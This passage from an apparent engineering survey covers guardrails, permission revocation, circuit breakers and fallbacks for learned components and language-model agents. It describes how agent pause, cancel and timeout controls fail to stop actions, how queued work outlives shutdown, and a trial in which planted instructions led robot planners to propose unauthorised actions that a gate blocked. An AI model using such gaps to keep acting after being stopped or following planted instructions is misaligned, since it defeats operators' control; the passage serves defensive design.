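| P5. Decision overhead | The model saves more time than it takes to run |
| P6. Fairness and liveness | System-wide goals still hold, such as a limit on how long any task waits for the processor |

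A model can violate P5 while all its predictions are correct. If a prediction takes 20 microseconds and saves 15 on average, the system runs faster without the model.

When a check fails, the guardrail can take one of four actions, including *report*, *replace* and *retrain*. *Report* records what happened, which suits early warnings such as drifting inputs. *Replace* switches to the fallback after illegal outputs or repeated bad decisions. *Retrain* updates the model offline on newer data, so it gives no protection until the new model is ready.

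The fourth action, *deprioritise*, frees resources by lowering the priority of running tasks or ending them. The name is misleading because the action changes the workload and leaves the model with its full authority. Saxena and colleagues compare it to Linux ending a program when memory runs out, and recommend it only where falling back to an existing policy is not feasible.

None of the four actions limits a model's outputs or restricts it to giving advice, so the guardrail has no step between recording a problem and replacing the model. This is reasonable in an operating system, where the older policy can usually take over at once. Engineers building a vehicle or a software agent would probably have to add intermediate steps.

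Saxena and colleagues also warn that guardrails can conflict, so that correcting one violation causes another and the system switches back and forth. Hysteresis in each guardrail may not prevent this, because the violations are real. A simple remedy is to have one controller set the permission level, using the strictest level that any guardrail requests. No guardrail can then restore permissions that another has revoked, although the component will spend more time restricted.

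### How a withdrawal takes effect

A decision to revoke a permission can take effect in three ways:

- **A check at every action.** A gate looks up the component's current permissions before letting each action through.
- **A lease.** The permission expires by itself unless the system renews it, so the system revokes it by not renewing it.
- **A revocation list.** The system publishes a list of cancelled permissions, and every service that accepts the component's actions refreshes its copy at fixed intervals.

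These methods differ in how many actions a failing component can start before it loses its authority. If it takes *r* actions a second, the worst case is

r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the component takes 5 actions a second, the monitor needs 10 seconds to detect the failure, and the decision takes 1 second.

| Method | Longest time to take effect | Actions let through |
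|---|---|---|
| Check at every action | None | Up to 55 |
| 10-second lease | 10 s | Up to 105 |
| Revocation list, refreshed every 30 s | 30 s | Up to 205 |
| 60-second lease | 60 s | Up to 355 |

The figures for leases assume that the system renewed the lease just before the decision. On average, a 60-second lease has 30 seconds left, which gives 205 actions.

The choice of method matters most when detection is fast. If the monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, as it might for a slow decline, the component takes about 3,000 actions before the decision, and a 60-second lease adds only 300. Speeding up the monitor would then help much more than shortening the lease.

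Checking every action takes more work than renewing leases. With 1,000 such components, a gate has to handle 5,000 checks a second, while 60-second leases need only about 17 renewals a second. A lease also expires without any message, so it works even if the component loses contact with the rest of the system. A service with an old revocation list, by contrast, keeps accepting cancelled permissions until it can refresh its copy. Leases depend on accurate clocks, and they don't limit a component that suddenly acts much faster than usual unless each lease also sets a maximum number of actions.

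*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that combines these methods for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that states what the robot may do, where, with which objects and until when. Before each action, the gate checks that the mission has not expired, is not listed in a registry as revoked or completed, belongs to this robot and covers the action.

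Restoring the registry from an old backup can accidentally undo a revocation and make a cancelled mission valid again. To prevent this, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest storage that survives a crash, a counter that can only go up, or a copy on another trusted machine.

A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks for language-model agents. None fully prevented the actions that an operator would expect them to stop. In some cases, a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In others, a pause for human approval stopped one branch of the work while a parallel branch continued.

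Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that adds about a millisecond to each write. In the tests it blocked every violation, provided no action could bypass it. The pause problem may be rare in everyday use. On a benchmark of realistic tasks, the models made their changes one after another, so no parallel branch was running during a pause.

### What an off switch misses

The 55 actions in the example are only those the component starts before it loses its permissions, and some will still be running afterwards. If each action takes four seconds, 20 are in progress at any moment. Other effects can last much longer.

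| What remains | Example | How to stop it | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-flight actions | A payment request that a bank has received | Ask the bank to cancel it | Sometimes, through a refund |
| Queued work | A job scheduled for tonight | Check the permission again when the job starts | Nothing to undo if the check comes in time |
| Cached decisions | A delivery route that the model chose this morning | Give every decision an expiry time | Only the part not yet carried out |
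| Copies of credentials | An access token saved by another program | Cancel every token that comes from the same permission | No, if someone has already used it to read data |
| Permissions passed on | A second agent that does part of the task | Record who authorised whom and revoke the whole chain | Depends on what the second agent did |
| Half-changed state | A database with half its records moved | Run a clean-up routine | Yes, if the system kept a copy of the earlier state |

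Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show how an apparently complete shutdown can fail. In their example, an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator successfully cancels the task and revokes the agent's access token, and the agent's process ends. But because the queue had already accepted the message, a worker on another machine can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a final action.

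If the worker also serves a second task with its own valid permission, shutting it down too would be a mistake. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue, but only on the authority of the second task. They also place a check, which they call a fence, at every service where an action takes effect. The fence rejects any action that depends on the revoked permission, however long ago the agent requested the action.

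In the tests, the late action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that revoked the permission centrally but had no fences. The fences rejected it in four runs, including one after a restart. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the logic of the design but are weak evidence of how it would work in practice.

The design can also report a shutdown as "indeterminate", meaning that it may or may not be complete. A timeout never counts as success. The status stays indeterminate if an outside service offers no way to block an action, check its progress or confirm that it has ended, and if its permissions never expire. This is inconvenient for an operator but better than a false confirmation.

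The system may also not know whether a single action took effect. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item. The agent sends the order, and the connection times out. Revoking its permission now prevents a second order but doesn't reveal whether the first one went through. The system has to ask the shop, and until it gets an answer it should count the item as bought. Otherwise another agent sharing the budget might buy a second one.

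Many services use identification numbers to detect repeated orders. Zhou and Zhang point out that this may fail with a language-model agent, which can respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it or using a different tool. The service then treats the result as a new order.

### Preparing actions so that the system can undo them

Metere calls an action reversible if the system can on its own restore the earlier state from a recent copy. A change to a file qualifies if the system holds it in memory until someone confirms it. Sending an email, posting in public and deleting a file from someone else's storage do not qualify. A *compensating action* such as a refund can repair some of the damage, but Zhou and Zhang note that nothing can reverse the disclosure of private information.

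Holding actions back for a short time can therefore be more effective than revoking permissions quickly. In the earlier example, the system needs 11 seconds to detect the failure and decide. If it holds every outgoing action for 15 seconds, all 55 are still waiting when it decides, and it can discard them. This delays every action by 15 seconds, including the good ones, which is acceptable for emails and most payments but impossible for steering.

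Stopping immediately can leave the system in a worse state than letting the current action finish. A robot arm that loses its controller during a lift may drop what it is holding, and an interrupted database update may leave half the records in a new format. Metere nevertheless recommends that, at the next check, the system remove add-ons from a signer it no longer trusts, without letting them finish their work, though he says the details need more research. Other designs wait, as Chen's did by letting a robot arm finish its current batch of movements. Engineers can mark the points in each action where stopping is safe, so that the system can stop at the next one unless continuing even that far is too dangerous.

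*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, puts the work in this order:

1. Revoke the original permission.
2. Mark every permission that came from it as invalid and notify the running agents.
3. Stop new work, then cancel or contain actions in progress according to the kind of effect they have, and report any agent that could not be reached.
4. Revoke leases and credentials held outside the system, where the outside services support this.
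5. Record how long the revocation took to spread, which actions finished before it arrived, and what risk remains.
6. Call in people if the revocation took longer than the operator's stated limit.

The last step requires the operator to choose a limit in advance. The operator can use the exposure formula to set an initial limit, then run regular drills to check whether real revocations stay within that limit.

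### SOL, a worked design from 2022

SOL (Safe On-Node Learning), published in 2022 by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft and two American universities, shows how these parts can fit together in one system. At that time, 77 kinds of management program ran on Microsoft's Azure servers, and none of them learned from data on the server itself. The researchers estimated that 35% could benefit from doing so, and built three examples. SmartOverclock raises the processor's speed when this would make a customer's program faster. SmartHarvest lends out idle processor cores, and SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory.

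SOL divides each program into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, discards invalid readings, updates the model and makes predictions. The actuator loop takes the actions, and it continues at regular intervals even if the model loop is slow or has failed. Four safeguards connect them:

- **Predictions expire.** Each prediction works like a lease on a single decision. If no valid one is available, the actuator takes a safe action, such as returning the processor to its normal speed.
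- **Default predictions replace bad ones.** SOL regularly checks the model's accuracy. While the model fails this check, the actuator receives cautious default predictions, which also expire. The model continues to learn and predict in the background, so it has a chance to recover.
- **A second check measures the effect on customers and the server.** It ignores the model's internal state. SmartHarvest, for example, measures how long customers' programs wait for a processor core, and returns all borrowed cores if the wait is too long.
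- **A clean-up function restores the server.** Engineers can call it at any time without knowing how the program works, even if the program has crashed, and calling it twice does no harm.

The clean-up function deals with the half-changed state that a plain off switch would leave behind. If SmartHarvest stopped without running it, customers might not get their cores back.

Wang and colleagues tested the safeguards by causing faults on purpose.

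| Fault | What they measured | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always picks the highest speed, for a program limited by its disk | Extra power used | 268% | 18% |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds just as a program becomes idle | Extra power used | 36% | 3% |
| 5% of readings are invalid | Loss of performance | 17% | None |
| The model learns from misleading data, recorded while all cores are busy | Increase in the slowest response times | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |
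| Memory use changes abruptly and often | Share of time the memory target is met | 66% | 90% |

In the last test, the check on customers and the server by itself corrected single problems at once, but recovery took several minutes when the model stayed inaccurate for longer. The accuracy check prevented this delay by keeping the bad predictions from reaching the actuator.

Some faults did no harm even without a safeguard. For example, the model that always picked the highest speed worked well for a storage program that always benefits from a faster processor. But Wang and colleagues point out that the program could change its behaviour at any time, and the broken model would not react.

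All these tests ran on a single server, and the designers chose faults that their safeguards were meant to handle. The results are good evidence that each safeguard works against its own kind of fault, but they don't show how often such faults occur in a real data centre or how well SOL would handle an unexpected one. SmartHarvest needed little extra code, growing from 1,900 lines in its original version to 1,990 in SOL with all the safeguards.

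Three years later, Saxena and colleagues criticised SOL for tying its checks too closely to each program. Developers have to write new checks for every learned component, and no check covers a property that depends on several components together, such as fair access to the processor. This criticism is only partly right, because SOL does measure some effects on customers. But if customers wait too long for a core, SmartHarvest returns its borrowed cores even if another program caused the delay. In that case, SmartHarvest would lose its authority and the delay would continue.

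The guardrails of Saxena and colleagues avoid this by checking properties of the whole system from outside the components. They still have to identify the responsible component before restricting it, and the short paper doesn't explain how. The paper's only experiment covers one component, while SOL has results for three. An engineer could use both, putting SOL's safeguards inside each program and a few system-wide checks outside.

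### When the gate cannot decide

Sometimes a gate can't check whether a permission is still valid, for example because the registry doesn't respond. It can then *fail open*, letting the action through, or *fail closed*, refusing it. Most security designs fail closed. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate refuses an action or asks for clarification if any required information is missing or ambiguous. Metere treats a request for human approval as refused if nobody answers in time.

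Refusing every action is dangerous when a machine is moving, because a car that needs permission to brake could crash while waiting for it. A system that fails closed therefore needs a small set of emergency actions that are always allowed, such as braking, holding position, closing a valve or returning to default settings. Engineers must approve this set before deployment, and the learned component must not be able to extend it. The actions must also work without the network, the registry or the learned component, since any of these may have caused the emergency.

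Chepuri and Srivastava put an emergency controller in the trusted part of their system, out of reach of the language model, but their proofs don't cover how it behaves. Even a simple emergency action needs its own safety analysis. Hard braking is usually safe, but it can cause an accident on ice or when a lorry is close behind.

Failing closed can also turn a small fault into a large one. If a thousand robots check the same registry before every action, they all stop when it fails. Leases make this less likely, because a robot with at least 30 seconds left on its lease can work through a 30-second outage. In the earlier example, a 60-second lease allowed up to 300 more actions than checking every action, and the operator gets this tolerance for outages in return. A sensible compromise is to use leases for actions that the system can undo and to check the registry before every action that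 it can't.

### Provoked revocation

Any mechanism that can switch off a component also gives an attacker a way to disable that component. The attacker only has to make it look unreliable, without taking control of it. This is most serious when the component is a defence, such as the safety classifiers that Leong tested.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe attacks in which false warnings keep a robot standing still. Their main defence tracks where each piece of information comes from. Text on a sign or speech near the robot can influence the language model's plans, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the mission. In 240 trials with two language models, planted instructions led the models to propose an unauthorised action 109 times, and the gate that checks proposed actions rejected all 109.

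The trials were preliminary and don't show that the robot would finish its work. If the gate keeps rejecting the robot's proposals, the robot stands still, which may be all the attacker wants. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude flooding of the gate from their guarantees for this reason. Saxena and colleagues see a similar risk in retraining, because a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly to waste resources.

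Several precautions make provoked revocation less useful to an attacker:

- **Require independent evidence.** If the first alarm lowers permissions by only one level, the confirmation needed for full revocation should come from a signal that the same person could not easily influence, such as measured results.
- **Restrict the source.** If all the unusual inputs come from one user or program, the system can block that source and leave the component running for everyone else.
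- **Limit automatic responses.** The system can cap how often it retrains and call in a person after repeated alarms.
- **Improve the fallback.** An attacker gains little from disabling a component if the conservative path does the job nearly as well. The fallback for a safety classifier should be at least as strict as the classifier.

The first precaution delays the response to real failures. If the second signal takes another 10 seconds, the component in the earlier example can take up to 50 more actions, though with reduced permissions. A system can't use this precaution if it has to revoke everything at the first alarm because a single action could cause serious harm. An attacker may therefore sometimes be able to stop the system by triggering an alarm.

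The same conflict arises over who may stop a machine. If only authenticated operators can stop it, strangers can't disable it, but neither can a bystander who sees it about to hurt someone. One solution is to let anyone trigger a short stop and require an authenticated operator for a longer one. An attacker could still trigger short stops repeatedly, so the system should record each stop and alert staff if they become frequent.

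## Circuit breakers, degraded modes and testing the fallback

After a system withdraws a component's permissions, the rest of the system has to keep working. Engineers of large online services have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, mostly with parts that crash or hang rather than return wrong answers. Their standard tool, the circuit breaker, is a good starting point for learned components, but most of its settings have to change.

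### The breaker and one incident

A *circuit breaker* is software that stops calls to a failing part, waits, and lets a few trial calls through before resuming. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with making the idea popular. The breaker has three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

- **Closed.** Calls go through and the breaker counts failures. If it counts too many, it opens.
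- **Open.** The breaker rejects every call immediately, and the caller uses its fallback or reports an error. A timer runs.
- **Half-open.** When the timer ends, the breaker lets a limited number of trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If not, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The disk guardrail from the first section has no half-open state, so it stays off until somebody resets it. Closing the breaker straight after the wait would also be risky because, according to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a sudden flood of requests can make a recovering service fail again.

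The Java circuit breaker described in Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* opens by default when at least half of the last 100 calls have failed. After 60 seconds it allows ten trial calls, and it closes if fewer than half of them fail. Suppose an online shop uses these settings for a learned model that ranks products. The shop calls the model 20 times a second, gives up on a call after 2 seconds, and shows a stored list of bestsellers when it has no ranking.

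| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Closed | 80% of calls begin to hang |
| 12:00:02 | Closed | The first calls time out, and the breaker now counts 16 failures a second |
| 12:00:05 | Open | 50 of the last 100 calls have failed |
| 12:01:05 | Half-open | Ten trial calls go through, and about eight hang |
| 12:01:08 | Open | The trial has failed and the wait starts again |
| 12:01:30 | Open | Engineers repair the model's server |
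| 12:02:08 | Closed | A second set of ten trial calls has succeeded |

The breaker blocked roughly 2,400 calls, about 1,100 of which would have succeeded, but it kept the shop's own servers working. Each hanging call occupies a thread (one of a limited number of workers) for 2 seconds, so without the breaker 32 threads would have been waiting at any moment. If the shop has 40 threads in total, only eight would have remained for other work, such as searches and payments.

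Most of the lost calls came in the 38 seconds after the repair. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) suggests starting with a wait of 5 seconds, which would have restored the model within about eight seconds of the repair. But the breaker would have made about 110 trial calls during the outage instead of ten, and most of the shoppers involved would have waited 2 seconds for nothing. A breaker can also start with a short wait and lengthen it each time a trial fails.

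A breaker also needs enough traffic to measure a failure rate. Microsoft's default for its .NET software requires at least 100 calls in 30 seconds. If the shop spread its 20 calls a second evenly over ten machines, each with its own breaker, each breaker would handle only 60 calls in that time and would never open, even if every call failed. Microsoft's tuning guide recommends adjusting the settings until more than 50% of time windows have enough traffic, a share it calls the breaker's coverage.

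### Keeping a failure from spreading

Breakers react only after calls fail, which can be too late. If the shop waited 30 seconds before giving up on a call, hanging calls would fill all 40 threads within 2.5 seconds, long before the breaker counted its first failure.

Separate resource pools prevent this. The shop could allow the ranking model at most ten threads. When all ten are busy, further calls fail immediately and those shoppers see the bestsellers, while the other 30 threads keep handling searches and payments. Fowler notes that a full pool can also trip the breaker, which here would take less than a second. However, threads may sit idle in one pool while another runs short.

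*Load shedding* means refusing some requests before the servers become overloaded. It has to start early, because when an overloaded server crashes, its load moves to the remaining servers. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing the traffic to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, the traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

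Retrying failed requests makes an overload much worse. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which tries three times. A failing database at the bottom then receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. Amazon limits this by giving each caller a small allowance of retries that refills at a fixed rate.

A service can choose which requests to refuse. Netflix engineers explain in InfoQ's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* that requests started by a user can take capacity from less important traffic. A service can also answer every request less well. This is a *degraded mode*, a planned way of running with less function, quality or speed. For example, Google Search may sacrifice some accuracy when load is high, according to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*.

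Learned components are often the obvious thing to drop in an overload, because they need a lot of computing and the service can run without them. The system should then record that it switched the model off to save resources. It shouldn't lower the model's trust level, because an overload is no evidence that the model's answers have got worse.

### One breaker or many

Amazon engineer Marc Brooker objects that a circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a total one. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database that splits its records by first letter across three groups of servers. A convention for people named Aaron overloads the group for A to H. Opening the breaker cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose records are on servers that still work, while leaving it closed helps no one.

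The usual answer is to use several breakers. Microsoft advises against using one breaker for resources that can fail independently. InfoQ (2025) quotes Mike Haken of Amazon as saying that the company matches its breakers to the parts that tend to fail together, such as a single host or partition.

A partial failure in a learned component may not match any division between servers. The shop's model might rank products well for queries in English and badly for those in Polish. If 8% of queries are in Polish and the model gets all of them wrong, its overall failure rate rises by only 8 percentage points. A separate breaker for Polish would open, but at 1.6 calls a second it would need about 31 seconds to collect 50 failures, compared with 2.5 seconds for a model that fails on everything. Somebody would also need to have thought of dividing the traffic by language.

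### When a bad answer looks like a success

By default, Resilience4j counts only exceptions, the errors a program raises when a call fails. A learned component that gives a bad answer usually raises none. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company system that searched documents and used a language model to write answers from them. A scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model (software that turns text into numbers so that meanings can be compared), but incoming questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system kept producing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

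Paul and Nandy recommend a *quality gate*, a check between two components. Theirs requires an average similarity of at least 0.62, so it would have caught this fault almost immediately. A breaker can then count a rejected answer as a failure. Its other settings have to change as well:

- **Threshold.** A limit of 50% suits a server that has broken down. If a model's share of bad answers rises from 4% to 20%, it is in serious trouble, but the breaker would never open. A CUSUM or a pair of fast and slow memories should replace the simple count.
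- **Window.** Checking every answer may cost too much. If the shop checks 5% of its rankings, it gets one result a second, so even a complete failure takes 50 seconds to reach the limit.
- **Waiting time.** An overloaded server often recovers because the calls stop. A model that faces changed data will be just as wrong a minute later, so the end of the wait is only a reason to test it again.
- **Trial calls.** A model that is wrong 20% of the time has a 97% chance of passing Resilience4j's trial of ten calls. Under Microsoft's stricter rule, where a single failure reopens the breaker, it still passes 11% of the time.

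Ten trial calls are therefore far too few to show that a model is fit to return. They also expose users to an untrusted model. The shop can avoid this by running the trials in the background while it continues to show the bestsellers.

A breaker responds to a run of failures, so the system also needs a way to handle single bad answers. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends deciding separately for each request whether to fall back. If the main model is unsure or its answer breaks a rule, the request goes to a simpler model, then to hand-written rules, and finally to a person. Ordinary software makes this decision, so engineers can predict and audit it.

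Some recent designs for language-model agents still detect only visible errors. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes software that treats an agent's tools as nodes in a weighted graph and finds the working route with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the software gives any route through it infinite weight and calculates a new one. This gave correct results in all 19 test scenarios with 9 language-model calls, compared with 123 for a common method that calls the model at every step. But the tool monitor detects only timeouts, error replies and refused connections, so the software would keep routing through a payment tool that reported the wrong balance.

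Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, add a check of the result. In a test of 100 tasks with deliberately introduced faults, agents that only retried completed 94.5%, while agents that diagnosed the fault, chose a matching remedy and verified the outcome completed 98.8%. In a separate test with wrong but plausible results, verification reduced the share of undetected errors to zero. That result may not hold for unfamiliar errors, because the faults were scripted and the design handles only classes of failure defined in advance.

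### How far the 150-incident study carries

Paul and Nandy collected 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and identified 23 kinds of failure. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

They then built a test system with six components and scripted one fault for each kind. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard.

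| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Breaker that opens after 5 failures in 30 seconds and waits 30 seconds | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent declines in quality |
| Separate resource pools | 28% of simultaneous requests affected instead of 78% |

Quality gates caught 73% of silent failures in the test system. The safeguards never ran in the systems where the 150 incidents occurred, so the gates might not have caught the same share of the silent failures among those incidents.

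The scripted faults also came from the same list that Paul and Nandy used to design their safeguards. Each kind of failure got one script, however common it was in practice. Repeating a script 100 times shows how consistently a safeguard handles that one fault, so the stated margin of 6 percentage points around the 73% doesn't cover the variety of faults in real systems. A gate that rejected everything would catch every fault, so the gates' catch rate is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, which Paul and Nandy don't report.

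They acknowledge several limits, including having tested only one architecture. They report that systems with three or more safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for the slower systems, but they call the comparison naive because those systems had only basic monitoring, without even ordinary retries.

At least one of the incident descriptions can't be right as written. In it, a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programs, and a strict comparison then failed. Both programming languages use a standard number format in which those two values are identical. Engineers can reasonably borrow the study's list of failures and general design, but they should measure the benefits again on their own systems.

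### Amazon's case against fallbacks

All these designs depend on the fallback working. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson of AWS argues that fallbacks often fail, and says that Amazon almost never uses them for critical failures. He defines fallback as producing the same result in a different way. He prefers *failover*, which means trying again on another copy of the same system.

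His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site had begun showing delivery speeds for every product. The information came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the site's traffic, so each web server had a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up, and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the site would have stayed up and only the delivery speeds would have been missing.

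Gabrielson draws several objections from cases like this:

- **It rarely runs.** A bug can lie hidden for months or years, and by then the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works.
- **It is hard to test.** Switching off one cache would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when many failed together.
- **It can add load at the worst moment.** If caches answer 95% of requests, for example, losing them all multiplies the database's load by 20.
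- **It may be a poor choice anyway.** If the fallback is good enough, the service could use it all the time. If it isn't, an emergency is a bad time to start. Work on the main system usually improves reliability more.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the main system, or because everyone switches to it at once. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* illustrates the second case with an engineer whose home internet connection failed. He switched to his mobile phone, but many of his neighbours had done the same, and the mobile network slowed down.

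These are one company's experiences, reported without statistics, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Amazon, and most of it applies to learned components. The exception is the argument that a good fallback could run all the time, because a simple rule can be worse than a model under familiar conditions and better under new ones, as Buffer-Based was for video streaming. It therefore makes sense to use each where it does better.

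Amazon's preferred alternatives also help less after a distribution shift. Retrying the model will usually produce the same mistake, and a second copy has the same weakness. Engineers can improve a model's training, but they can't train it on conditions that nobody has seen yet.

### Making the fallback dependable

In *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, AWS recommends keeping a service's core function running with old data, substitute data or no data, but also advises against fallbacks in general. These recommendations are consistent if the degraded mode does less work than the normal one. In 2001, leaving out the delivery speeds would have met that condition, but the actual fallback did more work than normal operation.

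A simple rule can still create extra work elsewhere. In Google's video network, described earlier, switching off the model at peak times would increase the share of data missing from the cache by about 10%, and the servers behind the cache would have to supply that extra data.

Gabrielson recommends running both the main path and the fallback continuously and choosing between their answers at random, so that a fault in either soon becomes visible. Using the fallback for a small share of traffic adds little delay. In the flight search mentioned earlier, the fallback takes a third longer than the model, so using it for 2% of searches would raise the average time by less than 1%. Comparing the two paths' results also helps reveal when the model has become worse than the rule it replaced.

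A fallback that normally handles 2% of requests has to handle 50 times as many after a full switch, so it should be sized for the full load. Google recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to check that their degraded mode works. Similarly, an operator can run a few servers entirely on the fallback at a busy time, and occasionally a whole region. If full capacity is too expensive, the operator should decide in advance which requests to refuse.

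**The fallback should be independent of whatever failed.** Engineers can list everything that both the learned component and its fallback need, then check what happens if each one fails. A smaller language model from the same provider may go down in the same outage. A hand-written rule that reads the same corrupted data will fail along with the model, much as the crew of Air France flight 447 lost the same speed readings as their autopilot.

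**Servers should not all switch at once.** AWS varies the thresholds at which its servers change mode. If the switch takes a minute to spread through a fleet, the systems the fallback depends on have time to adjust. Some servers will then use the failing model for up to a minute longer, which is acceptable if the model ranks products but not if it controls a car.

### Guardrails that set each other off

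The guardrail conflicts mentioned in the previous section can arise even in a simple system. Suppose a cache handles 1,000 requests a second, and a learned policy decides what to keep in it. One guardrail turns the policy off when the processor is more than 80% busy. Another turns it back on when more than 110 requests a second miss the cache and reach the database.

| State | Processor use | Requests reaching the database |
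|---|---|---|
| Policy on | 85% | 100 a second |
| Policy off | 75% | 120 a second |
| Policy on, 6% of requests refused | Just under 80% | 94 a second |

The first guardrail turns the policy off and the second turns it back on, so the system keeps switching between the two states. A single controller that applied the strictest request would stop the switching, but it would leave the policy off and the database over its limit. Refusing 6% of requests would satisfy both guardrails, but neither can set that rate. Engineers can find such conflicts before deployment by making a table like this one and checking whether any state passes every check.

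One learned component's fallback can also trigger another's by changing its inputs. Suppose a system replaces its summary-writing model with a simpler one. A classifier that reads the summaries now receives text unlike anything in its training data, its novelty detector raises an alarm, and the system restricts the classifier too. The alarm may be justified, since bad input can cause harm downstream, but if the classifier handles the simpler summaries well, restricting it only makes the outage larger. To prevent this, engineers can record reference data with each fallback active and have the novelty detector switch to the matching set when an earlier component changes mode.

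Google warns that complicated degraded modes can start unintentionally or enter feedback cycles, and recommends having a quick way to turn them off. Testing every combination of modes soon becomes impractical as components are added. Six components with one fallback each have 64 combinations. Testing each fallback alone and each pair together takes only 21 tests and will find conflicts between any two fallbacks.

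### A test of the whole cycle

Engineers can test a design by introducing a shift at a known time and following the system until it returns to normal. The procedure below uses the shop's ranking model, with a quality check on its answers.

1. **Set the limits first.** The shop might accept 500 extra bad rankings per incident.
2. **Prepare the shifts.** Altered copies of recorded traffic should include a sudden change, a slow one, one that affects only a small group, and a harmless one that the model handles well.
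3. **Replay the traffic at its peak rate.** The shift should begin at a random moment. The testers need to know the right answers, but the monitor should get only the information it would have in service.
4. **Keep the fallback running through the peak.** A few minutes are not enough, because queues and memory use can take longer to build up.
5. **End the shift and wait for restoration.**
6. **Repeat with a second fault.** The testers might disable something the fallback needs, or trigger another guardrail.
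7. **Repeat on a few live servers.** Netflix, for example, runs continuous load tests in which it deliberately causes faults.

| Measurement | What to record | Result that fails the design |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the shift to the alarm | No alarm, or one too late to stay within the harm limit |
| Excess authority | Actions the model takes beyond what its true accuracy justifies | More than 500 extra bad rankings |
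| Fallback quality under full load | Share of good answers and the slowest response times | Either misses its limit, or another service slows down |
| Time to restore | Time from the end of the shift to full permissions | Over the limit, or permissions return during the shift |
| Response to a harmless shift | Number and length of unnecessary restrictions | They cost more than the operator agreed to accept |
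| Stability | Number of changes of mode | The system keeps switching after conditions have settled |

Testers who know the right answers can check for excess authority more strictly than Shihab and colleagues did, because they can compare permissions with the model's true accuracy as well as with a readiness score.

A limit on total harm also works better than a limit on time. If a sudden shift raises the share of bad rankings by 30 percentage points, the shop produces six extra bad rankings a second and reaches its limit of 500 after 83 seconds. Detection, the decision and the switch must all fit within that time. If the same decline happens gradually over an hour, the shop reaches 500 after about 13 minutes, when the share of bad rankings has risen by only 6.5 percentage points. A monitor that waits for a large drop in quality would therefore pass a test with the sudden shift but fail one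 with the gradual decline.

If a design passes all *n* independent test runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 10% at that confidence level, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. This bound holds only for shifts like those tested, so people who did not design the safeguards should choose some of the test shifts.

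## Restoring permissions after re-verification

Operators learn much less about a component once they have restricted it. If its choices are only logged, nobody sees what results they would have had. An operator who wants to restore permissions therefore needs other evidence, and the usual ways of getting it all leave gaps.

### Shadow running, replay and staged return

In *shadow running*, the component receives live inputs, but the conservative path handles them and the system only records what the component would have done. This tests the component under current conditions without putting users at risk. For the disk predictor from the first section, it gives better evidence than normal use, because every read goes to its drive, so the kernel can also count needless refusals.

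Shadow running is less informative when the component's choices change what happens next. If a learned driver would have changed lanes but the fallback stays in its lane, the log doesn't record how the learned driver would have coped in the other lane. Their agreement rate doesn't help much, because a component that always copied the fallback would score 100% and add nothing. The informative cases are the disagreements, but in those the log records only the result of the fallback's choice. Even the disk test has this problem, because the network would send many reads to other drives and make them busier.

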